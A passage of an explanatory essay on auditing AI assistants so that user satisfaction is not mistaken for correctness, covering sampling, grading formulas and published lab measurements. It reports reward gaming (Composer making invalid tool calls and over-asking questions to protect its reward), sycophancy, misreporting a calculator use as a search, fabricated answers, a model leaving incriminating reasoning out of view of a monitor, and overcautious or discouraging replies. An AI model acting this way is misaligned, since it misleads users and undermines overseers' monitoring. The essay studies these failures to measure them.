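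Messages containing "bye" probably explain little of the increase. If they get twice as many hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which the researchers also observed. Nobody could have identified that tone as a fault just by searching for a word. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

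In the other case, users were less pleased than the model predicted. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to make people chat more, and the main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences. That model usually rated a new version's answers above the old one's in 50–65% of comparisons. For the twelfth version, the figure rose to 70.7% on users' conversations, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. A second warning was available before release, because the new version won only 43.7% of the same comparisons on conversations from Meta's internal testers.

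Nie and colleagues then set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, and the next three versions did better. The exact figure is based on one failure, but a ceiling makes sense because a result far outside the usual range is more likely to come from training that exploits a weakness in the reward model than from a sudden improvement in the assistant.

Meta also decided not to use models that predict thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. It used their predictions only to help rank candidate answers for the training data, which limits how far the trained model can exploit them. The predictions favoured long answers over useful questions, because users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer. Thumbs-up ratings also clustered at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common.

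Correcting a known bias in the reward doesn't always work. When Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Training on programmers' reactions

Programming should be well suited to learning from users, since programmers can run the code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, first tried this with a feature that suggests the next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the feature on which suggestions users accept and reject. The company later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company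 collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the result.

In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The first result is more convincing because keeping code takes more commitment than pressing a thumbs-up, and the programmer has more time to notice a faulty edit. Programmers can still keep faulty code without realizing it.

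Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failure didn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad results.

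The second was harder to recognize as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and an edit it didn't make couldn't lower the reward. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Some of those questions were presumably worthwhile, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many, and the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

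Meta's reward discouraged clarifying questions and Cursor's encouraged too many, so which way a reward distorts the model's behavior depends on small details of how the developer scores users' reactions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a greater risk when a model trains on live reactions, but also more likely to be exposed, because real users trying to finish their work won't tolerate it. Each attempt then works like a bug report about the training system. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Both of the tricks they describe left users without the work they had asked for, and the second showed up in a simple count of edits. But code that looks finished and fails only on rare inputs would satisfy users for weeks and might never produce a bug report. This kind of failure is why the 2026 Copilot study warns against using its satisfaction equation to optimize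 an assistant.

### Faults that only users found

Operators should still pay attention to users. Benchmarks also miss problems, and some real faults were discovered only because people complained.

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reported that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

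| Change | What the company's checks had shown | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent and preferred to wait |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use found no problem | A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful |
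| An instruction to write shorter messages | Weeks of testing found no decline | Coding quality fell; a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic credited users who had sent reports through the product or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. In a similar case the year before, Anthropic said its evaluations had missed a decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

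The first change is also a case where users' preferences were a good guide to quality. They chose slower, more intelligent answers over faster ones, the opposite of what a model that penalizes delay would predict. The GPT-4o update lasted only a few days because users objected so loudly.

In most of these cases, though, the useful feedback described what had gone wrong. At first, Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, so a satisfaction score averaged over all users might not have changed much. Detailed complaints helped engineers find the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but finding it still took more than a week.

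Written feedback may also be better for training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that a model improved on reasoning and other tasks by learning from users' comments in ordinary conversations. A comment such as "you forgot the leap years" contains information about the right answer that a thumbs-down lacks.

Negative ratings are still useful for choosing which answers to investigate. According to OpenAI's second account, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and an engineer who investigates one can find out whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome. If the landlord really may keep the deposit, the engineer leaves the answer alone, but training that penalizes answers with a thumbs-down makes the assistant less likely to repeat the correct answer.

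## Testing the score and reporting correctness beside it

Investigating complaints reveals the errors that users noticed. To find the rest, an operator has to audit a sample of conversations that includes answers nobody complained about. Graders judge the answers without seeing how users reacted, and the operator compares their grades with satisfaction. The invented Versions A and B can show how large such an audit must be. Version A gets 20% of answers wrong and satisfies 85.8% of users, while Version B gets 30% wrong and satisfies 86.9%.

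### Drawing the sample

The sample should include unrated conversations, because the few users who leave ratings may be unusual. A simple random sample includes them, but it may contain very few of the conversations where bad answers do the most harm. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of conversations asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships. At those rates, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about seven requests for relationship advice.

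The operator can instead group the logged conversations by topic, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and predicted satisfaction, then sample at random within each group. Grouping by predicted satisfaction helps because engineers tend to read the lowest-scoring conversations, while most of the errors that users missed are in high-scoring ones.

Each group's result then needs a weight equal to its share of traffic. Suppose the operator grades 100 of Version A's answers in each of three groups:

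| Group | Share of traffic | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for the user to check | 70% | 14% |
| Hard to check, low stakes | 25% | 32% |
| Hard to check, high stakes | 5% | 44% |

The weighted error rate is 0.70 × 14% + 0.25 × 32% + 0.05 × 44% = 20%. Without weights, the error rate is 90 out of 300, or 30%, which would make Version A look as inaccurate as Version B.

Equal groups make the overall figure slightly less precise (±5.3 points, compared with ±4.5 for a simple random sample of 300), but they reduce the margin for high-stakes answers to about ±10 points. A simple random sample would contain only about 15 such answers, and the margin would be ±25 points.

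### Grading correctness and honesty

Graders should see the conversation up to the answer, but not the user's reaction, the rating or which version wrote the answer. They need to grade correctness and honesty separately. To grade honesty, they also need a record of the assistant's actions, because the final message can't show whether the assistant ran the tests it mentions.

An operator should report both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error, since a user who acts on a whole answer relies on every claim in it. The two rates can improve by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but only 3% fewer answers contained an error. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 made more claims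 per answer. For example, if each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the chance per claim falls to 4% but the answer has 12 claims, the figure is still 39%.

Some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, have no right answer, and graders should record "not applicable" for these instead of inventing a grade. But many open-ended answers contain something graders can check. For example, a reply about a quarrel may state confidently what an absent partner was thinking, although the assistant has heard only one side.

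Anthropic measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. A classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

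Rubrics are another option. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, has a separate list of scoring criteria for each conversation. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2, slightly above GPT-5's 63.1, but its answers were 45% longer. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. A correctness measure can also be biased towards a style of writing, so an operator should check for this bias before using the measure to correct a satisfaction score.

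### How many answers to grade

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, an operator needs roughly this many answers from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Their sum squared is about 7.85. For the rise in errors from 20% to 30%:

n = 7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

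For the rise in satisfaction from 85.8% to 86.85%:

n = 7.85 × (0.858 × 0.142 + 0.8685 × 0.1315) / 0.0105² = 7.85 × 0.236 / 0.00011 ≈ 17,000

If 5% of users leave a rating, collecting 17,000 ratings takes 340,000 conversations per version. Adding predicted ratings from a model as accurate as the one for OpenHands would reduce that number by only about 8%. So the harmful change is much easier to detect than the small gain in satisfaction, if somebody grades the answers.

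The figure of 290 applies to a simple random sample. With the three equal groups above, the operator would need roughly a third more. A sample of 290 is also large enough to detect only a large change. If errors rose by 3 points instead of 10, an audit of this size would detect the rise about one time in seven, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that a version was safe.

With 290 graded answers per version and a rating for each, the expected results are:

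| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, user satisfied | 209 | 183 |
| Correct, user dissatisfied | 23 | 20 |
| Wrong, user satisfied | 40 | 69 |
| Wrong, user dissatisfied | 18 | 18 |

The satisfied-but-wrong rate is 40/290, or 14%, for Version A and 69/290, or 24%, for Version B. Reading complaints isn't enough to find this difference, because both versions have 18 dissatisfied users with wrong answers (last row). An engineer who read only those users' conversations would conclude that the versions were equally accurate.

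Most sampled users won't have left a rating, so the operator has to ask them for one. Replacing missing ratings with predicted satisfaction would add prediction error to a table meant to measure the validity gap. At the extreme, a model that can't distinguish satisfied users from dissatisfied ones would give right and wrong answers the same satisfaction rate. The table would then show a satisfied-but-wrong rate of 0.20 × 85.8% = 17% for Version A, when the true rate is 14%.

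Expert time is the main constraint. At 15 minutes per answer, experts need 145 hours to grade 580 answers, which is practical for a major release but not for daily monitoring. Rare failures require far more grading, because an operator needs about 47,000 graded answers per version to confirm that a failure has fallen from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 2,000. A language model has to do the grading in an audit of that size.

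### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Language models make mistakes when they grade, and so do experts. An operator can correct for this if it knows two rates: s, the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and f, the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. If e is the true error rate, then:

Flagged = e × s + (1 − e) × f

e = (flagged − f) / (s − f)

A grader that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones will flag 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of Version A's answers and 31% of Version B's. The formula converts these back into 20% and 30%. But the grader's mistakes shrink the observed difference from 10 points to 7, so the audit now needs about 635 answers per version, which an automated grader can easily handle.

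The operator estimates s and f by having experts grade some of the same answers. If experts check 200 answers and find 50 wrong, chance errors in s and f make Version A's rate uncertain by about ±6 points. The difference between the versions is uncertain by only about ±2 points, because these errors shift both rates in the same direction.

This works only if the grader is equally good at grading both versions. Version B's errors may be harder to spot because its smoother writing can deceive a grader as well as a user. If the grader catches only 60% of Version B's errors, it flags 25% of its answers, almost the same as for Version A. An operator who applied Version A's correction would estimate Version B's error rate at 21% instead of the true 30%. Experts therefore need to check the grader again for every new version.

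False alarms distort a measured rate most when the failure is uncommon. If Anthropic's classifier hypothetically caught 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable ones, its measured rate of 9% would correspond to a true rate of about 5%, while its 25% for relationships would correspond to about 27%. Anthropic checked a small number of the classifier's decisions by hand and acknowledges that some conversations may have been miscategorized.

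Developers often publish an agreement rate instead of s and f. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access graded claims for factual errors, and people who independently checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. This gives some reason to trust the grader, but the 75% can't be used in the formula. It also probably doesn't come from a random sample of claims. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as false, so in a random sample, at least 12 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement would have to be claims that only the people thought false, which would fit poorly with the grader catching more errors.

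OpenAI's test of another monitor, which detects misbehaviour by coding agents, is closer to what the formula requires. The monitor caught 97.6% of serious cases in 21 real transcripts, but only 69% in 63 borderline ones. The value of s therefore depends on how obvious the failures are, so an operator should estimate it from ordinary cases rather than obvious ones.

### Changing one thing at a time

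An audit of real conversations shows how often satisfaction and correctness diverge, but not why. Matched pairs can show why. To make them, the operator copies real conversations, changes one thing in each copy, and measures how much the score changes.

| Change | What stays the same | What a score that tracked correctness would do |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer tone | Every fact, and the length | Stay about the same |
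| An inserted error | Tone and length | Fall |
| The user's stated opinion | The whole answer | Stay the same |

In the last test, one user writes that a landlord surely has to return the deposit, and the other writes that the landlord can probably keep it. Both get the same answer, that the landlord may keep it, so any difference in the score comes from whether the answer agreed with the user.

Someone should check that each edit changes only what it is meant to, because rewriting an answer warmly can easily drop a caveat. Including pairs that differ only by a neutral rewording also helps, because they show how much the score moves for no good reason. Some of the inserted errors should be easy for users to notice, such as a hotel over the stated budget, and others should be ones they could find only by opening a source.

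The operator should run the pairs on both the satisfaction model and people. Running them on the model shows which features of an answer it rewards. If the model's predictors come only from the user's messages, editing the answer can't change its score, which shows that the model depends on users to notice errors. Running the pairs on people, with each person seeing only one copy, shows whether the error affects satisfaction. If the error lowers people's satisfaction but not the model's score, the model has a prediction error. If it lowers neither, the problem is the validity gap.

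The results also show how many errors a charming style can offset:

Extra errors = gain in score from the style / loss in score per error

If a warmer tone adds 0.05 stars to every answer and each error subtracts 0.5 stars, the error rate can rise by 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 percentage points, without changing the average score. Version A and Version B differ only in this change of tone and the resulting 10-point difference in error rate.

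In published experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeing with the user raised rated quality by 8–15% of the scale's range. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated fabricated answers about 19% of the range below correct ones. These figures suggest that agreement offsets roughly two fifths to four fifths of the rating lost to a fabricated answer. But the studies used different scales and covered different subjects (quarrels and facts), so an operator shouldn't use these numbers in place of its own test.

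### Replaying old conversations before a release

An operator can also give both versions the same requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, delete the old model's reply to each and everything after it, and have the new model reply instead. A language model then grades the new replies using instructions that the researchers fixed in advance. After the release, they grade real traffic with the same instructions to see how well the earlier grades predicted the new ones.

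Replaying needs fewer grades because both versions answer the same easy and hard requests. Suppose Version B is wrong and Version A is right on 15% of requests, and the reverse is true on 5%. The variance of the difference is then 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the audit needs 7.85 × 0.19 / 0.01, or about 150 requests. With two answers per request, that makes 300 graded answers, compared with 580 for separate samples.

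No user reads the new replies, so the method can't measure satisfaction, but the operator can use it to find out that Version B makes more errors before those errors mislead anyone.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested the method on misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, and on disallowed content. Their forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where the true rate changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

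Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no more accurate than assuming nothing would change. Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce. A replay is therefore a good way to find a large rise in a model's errors, but it doesn't replace measurement after release.

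### What laboratories measure in production

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish parts of such an audit, mostly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI began measuring sycophancy in real traffic. In early A/B tests comparing GPT-5's main chat model with GPT-4o, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052.

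OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If a similar grader produced the published figures, some of the apparent improvement may be flattery that the grader doesn't detect. The A/B figures are relative, so they don't show how many replies were still sycophantic.

The GPT-5 card gives absolute rates of factual errors on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The values below come from the accompanying OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

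| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column is useful because a model can make fewer errors by saying less. GPT-5 main made about 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so brevity may account for some of its improvement. GPT-5 thinking improved much more, with only slightly fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o.

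OpenAI also measures honesty in production. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies in A/B traffic were deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deceptive replies include those that fabricate citations, misreport what a tool returned or sound more confident than the model's own reasoning justified. But the card also reports failures that this average doesn't reflect. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and demanded a strict answer format, GPT-5.2 invented an answer 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3%.

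OpenAI's launch announcement and system card for GPT-5.2 also differ in emphasis when describing its accuracy. The announcement reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on a set of ChatGPT queries, with a search tool and maximum reasoning effort. The card describes the two models' accuracy as about equal, or slightly better for GPT-5.2. An operator should audit accuracy under the settings its users get.

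OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast how GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, would behave. It predicted 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer cases of misreporting whether work was complete. It used a lenient 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories, as in the study of GPT-5.4, about two would appear to change by chance alone.

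More recent cards give less information about ordinary factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer errors on three sets of difficult prompts but warns that these aren't production rates. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same warning. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who pointed out that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

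Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether old mistakes recur, but they are a poor basis for an audit. They contain only errors that somebody noticed, so they leave out errors that went unnoticed by satisfied users. They also favour the newer model, since older models' mistakes determined which conversations went into the test. The same applies to Anthropic's stress test, in which new models continued conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic made the test hard by presenting the sycophantic messages to the new model as its own, but the result doesn't show how often the model flatters people in ordinary use.

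The Astra card also shows why s needs checking for every version. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of its predecessor's, flags would fall by half even if Astra behaved no better. OpenAI saw Astra leave out such information mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade monitors, so at least part of the drop in flags probably reflects better behaviour.

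None of these published figures separates satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect thumbs ratings and grade conversations, so they could estimate how often users are satisfied with wrong answers, but they would need ratings from more than the few users who volunteer them.

### Privacy and later outcomes

Grading requires a person or program to read people's conversations, and the limits laboratories place on this also limit the audit. OpenAI removes identifying details and uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People asking about a divorce or an illness may well be more likely than average to choose a temporary chat, so the sample may underrepresent some of the highest-stakes conversations.

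Anthropic had Claude classify its sample of conversations so that employees didn't have to read them. People checked the classifier only on conversations that users had shared through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Nearly all conversations are unrated, and the classifier's accuracy on those is therefore less certain.

Removing personal details can also create apparent errors. When OpenAI's graders found more fabricated facts in GPT-5.5's replies than in its predecessor's, the company suspected that its de-identification was causing some of the false alarms.

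The operator would do better to contact a random sample of users and ask each for a rating, permission to have an expert read the conversation, and permission to contact them again. Some will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree, but the operator can at least compare the two groups' topics and predicted satisfaction. Outside auditors have fewer options. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from the public data are accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large problem.

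Operators can learn about outcomes if users agree to be contacted again. Anthropic notes that transcripts don't show what people did with the guidance they received, and proposes follow-up interviews. The right delay depends on the task: a day for a repaired program, a few weeks for a difficult conversation with a manager, and perhaps a year for a tax return. The operator should contact satisfied users as well as those who complained, and record which version of the assistant answered them, so that a late complaint doesn't count against a newer version.

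Outcomes can also reveal graders' mistakes. If an expert approved a tax answer and the tax office later rejected the deduction, the operator should check the expert's grade. But a bad outcome doesn't prove the answer was wrong, since a manager may refuse a raise even when the assistant gave good advice on how to ask for it.

### Combining correctness with satisfaction

The simplest way to use both figures is to add them with weights, as PARADISE does with success and costs, but a gain in one can then offset a loss in the other. Version B is 10 points less accurate than Version A and scores 1.05 points higher on satisfaction. If the operator adds raw percentages, Version B wins only when satisfaction has more than about 90% of the weight, so the sum seems unlikely to favor the less accurate version.

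But PARADISE converts its measures to standard deviations before adding them. If past versions had standard deviations of 0.5 points in satisfaction and 5 points in accuracy, Version B is 2.1 standard deviations better on satisfaction and 2.0 worse on accuracy, so with equal weights it scores higher overall. Equal weights here treat one point of satisfaction as worth ten points of accuracy, and few operators would agree to that exchange if they saw it stated this way.

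When satisfaction and correctness are added into one score, giving correctness more weight makes each error lower the score more, but higher satisfaction can still offset the loss. A developer who optimizes the combined score will improve whatever is easiest to improve, and making an assistant more agreeable is probably easier than making its answers about tax law more accurate.

A minimum requirement for correctness limits how much of it can be traded for satisfaction. The operator might release a version only if the audit shows that its error rate is at most a few points above the current version's, and then choose among the passing versions by satisfaction. OpenAI applied a broadly similar rule to Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

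Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one takes more graded answers than detecting that it is much worse. If both versions have a true error rate of 20%, an operator needs about 1,000 graded answers from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points, and about 6,300 from each to rule out a rise of 2. Replaying the same requests through both versions reduces the number of answers needed, and a language model can do most of the grading.

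The requirement should compare each release with the best earlier version. If it allows an error rate 2 points higher than the previous release's, the rate can rise 10 points over five releases without breaking the rule. High-stakes topics also need their own limit. In the example with three groups, the error rate on high-stakes questions could rise from 44% to 54% while adding only half a point to the overall rate.

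A limit on errors can make an assistant too cautious, because it can avoid being wrong by declining to answer. The GPT-5 card contains a striking case from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about as many correct answers as o4-mini and roughly a third as many wrong ones, because it usually declined questions it couldn't answer correctly. o4-mini could still get the higher satisfaction score, because people tend to rate refusals below even fabricated answers, as Nahar and colleagues found.

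Replies can also become too discouraging. Anthropic reported that sycophancy and hallucination had fallen markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. A single score combining these measures would probably have hidden that increase.

For this reason an operator should publish the figures separately, even if it uses a minimum requirement to decide on releases. A useful report would give the shares of answers that were correct, wrong and declined, the rate of dishonest replies, reported satisfaction and the satisfied-but-wrong rate, each with a margin of error and a breakdown by topic. The operator must still decide which version to release, but if it chooses Version B, the published figures will show that it accepted ten more wrong answers in every hundred.
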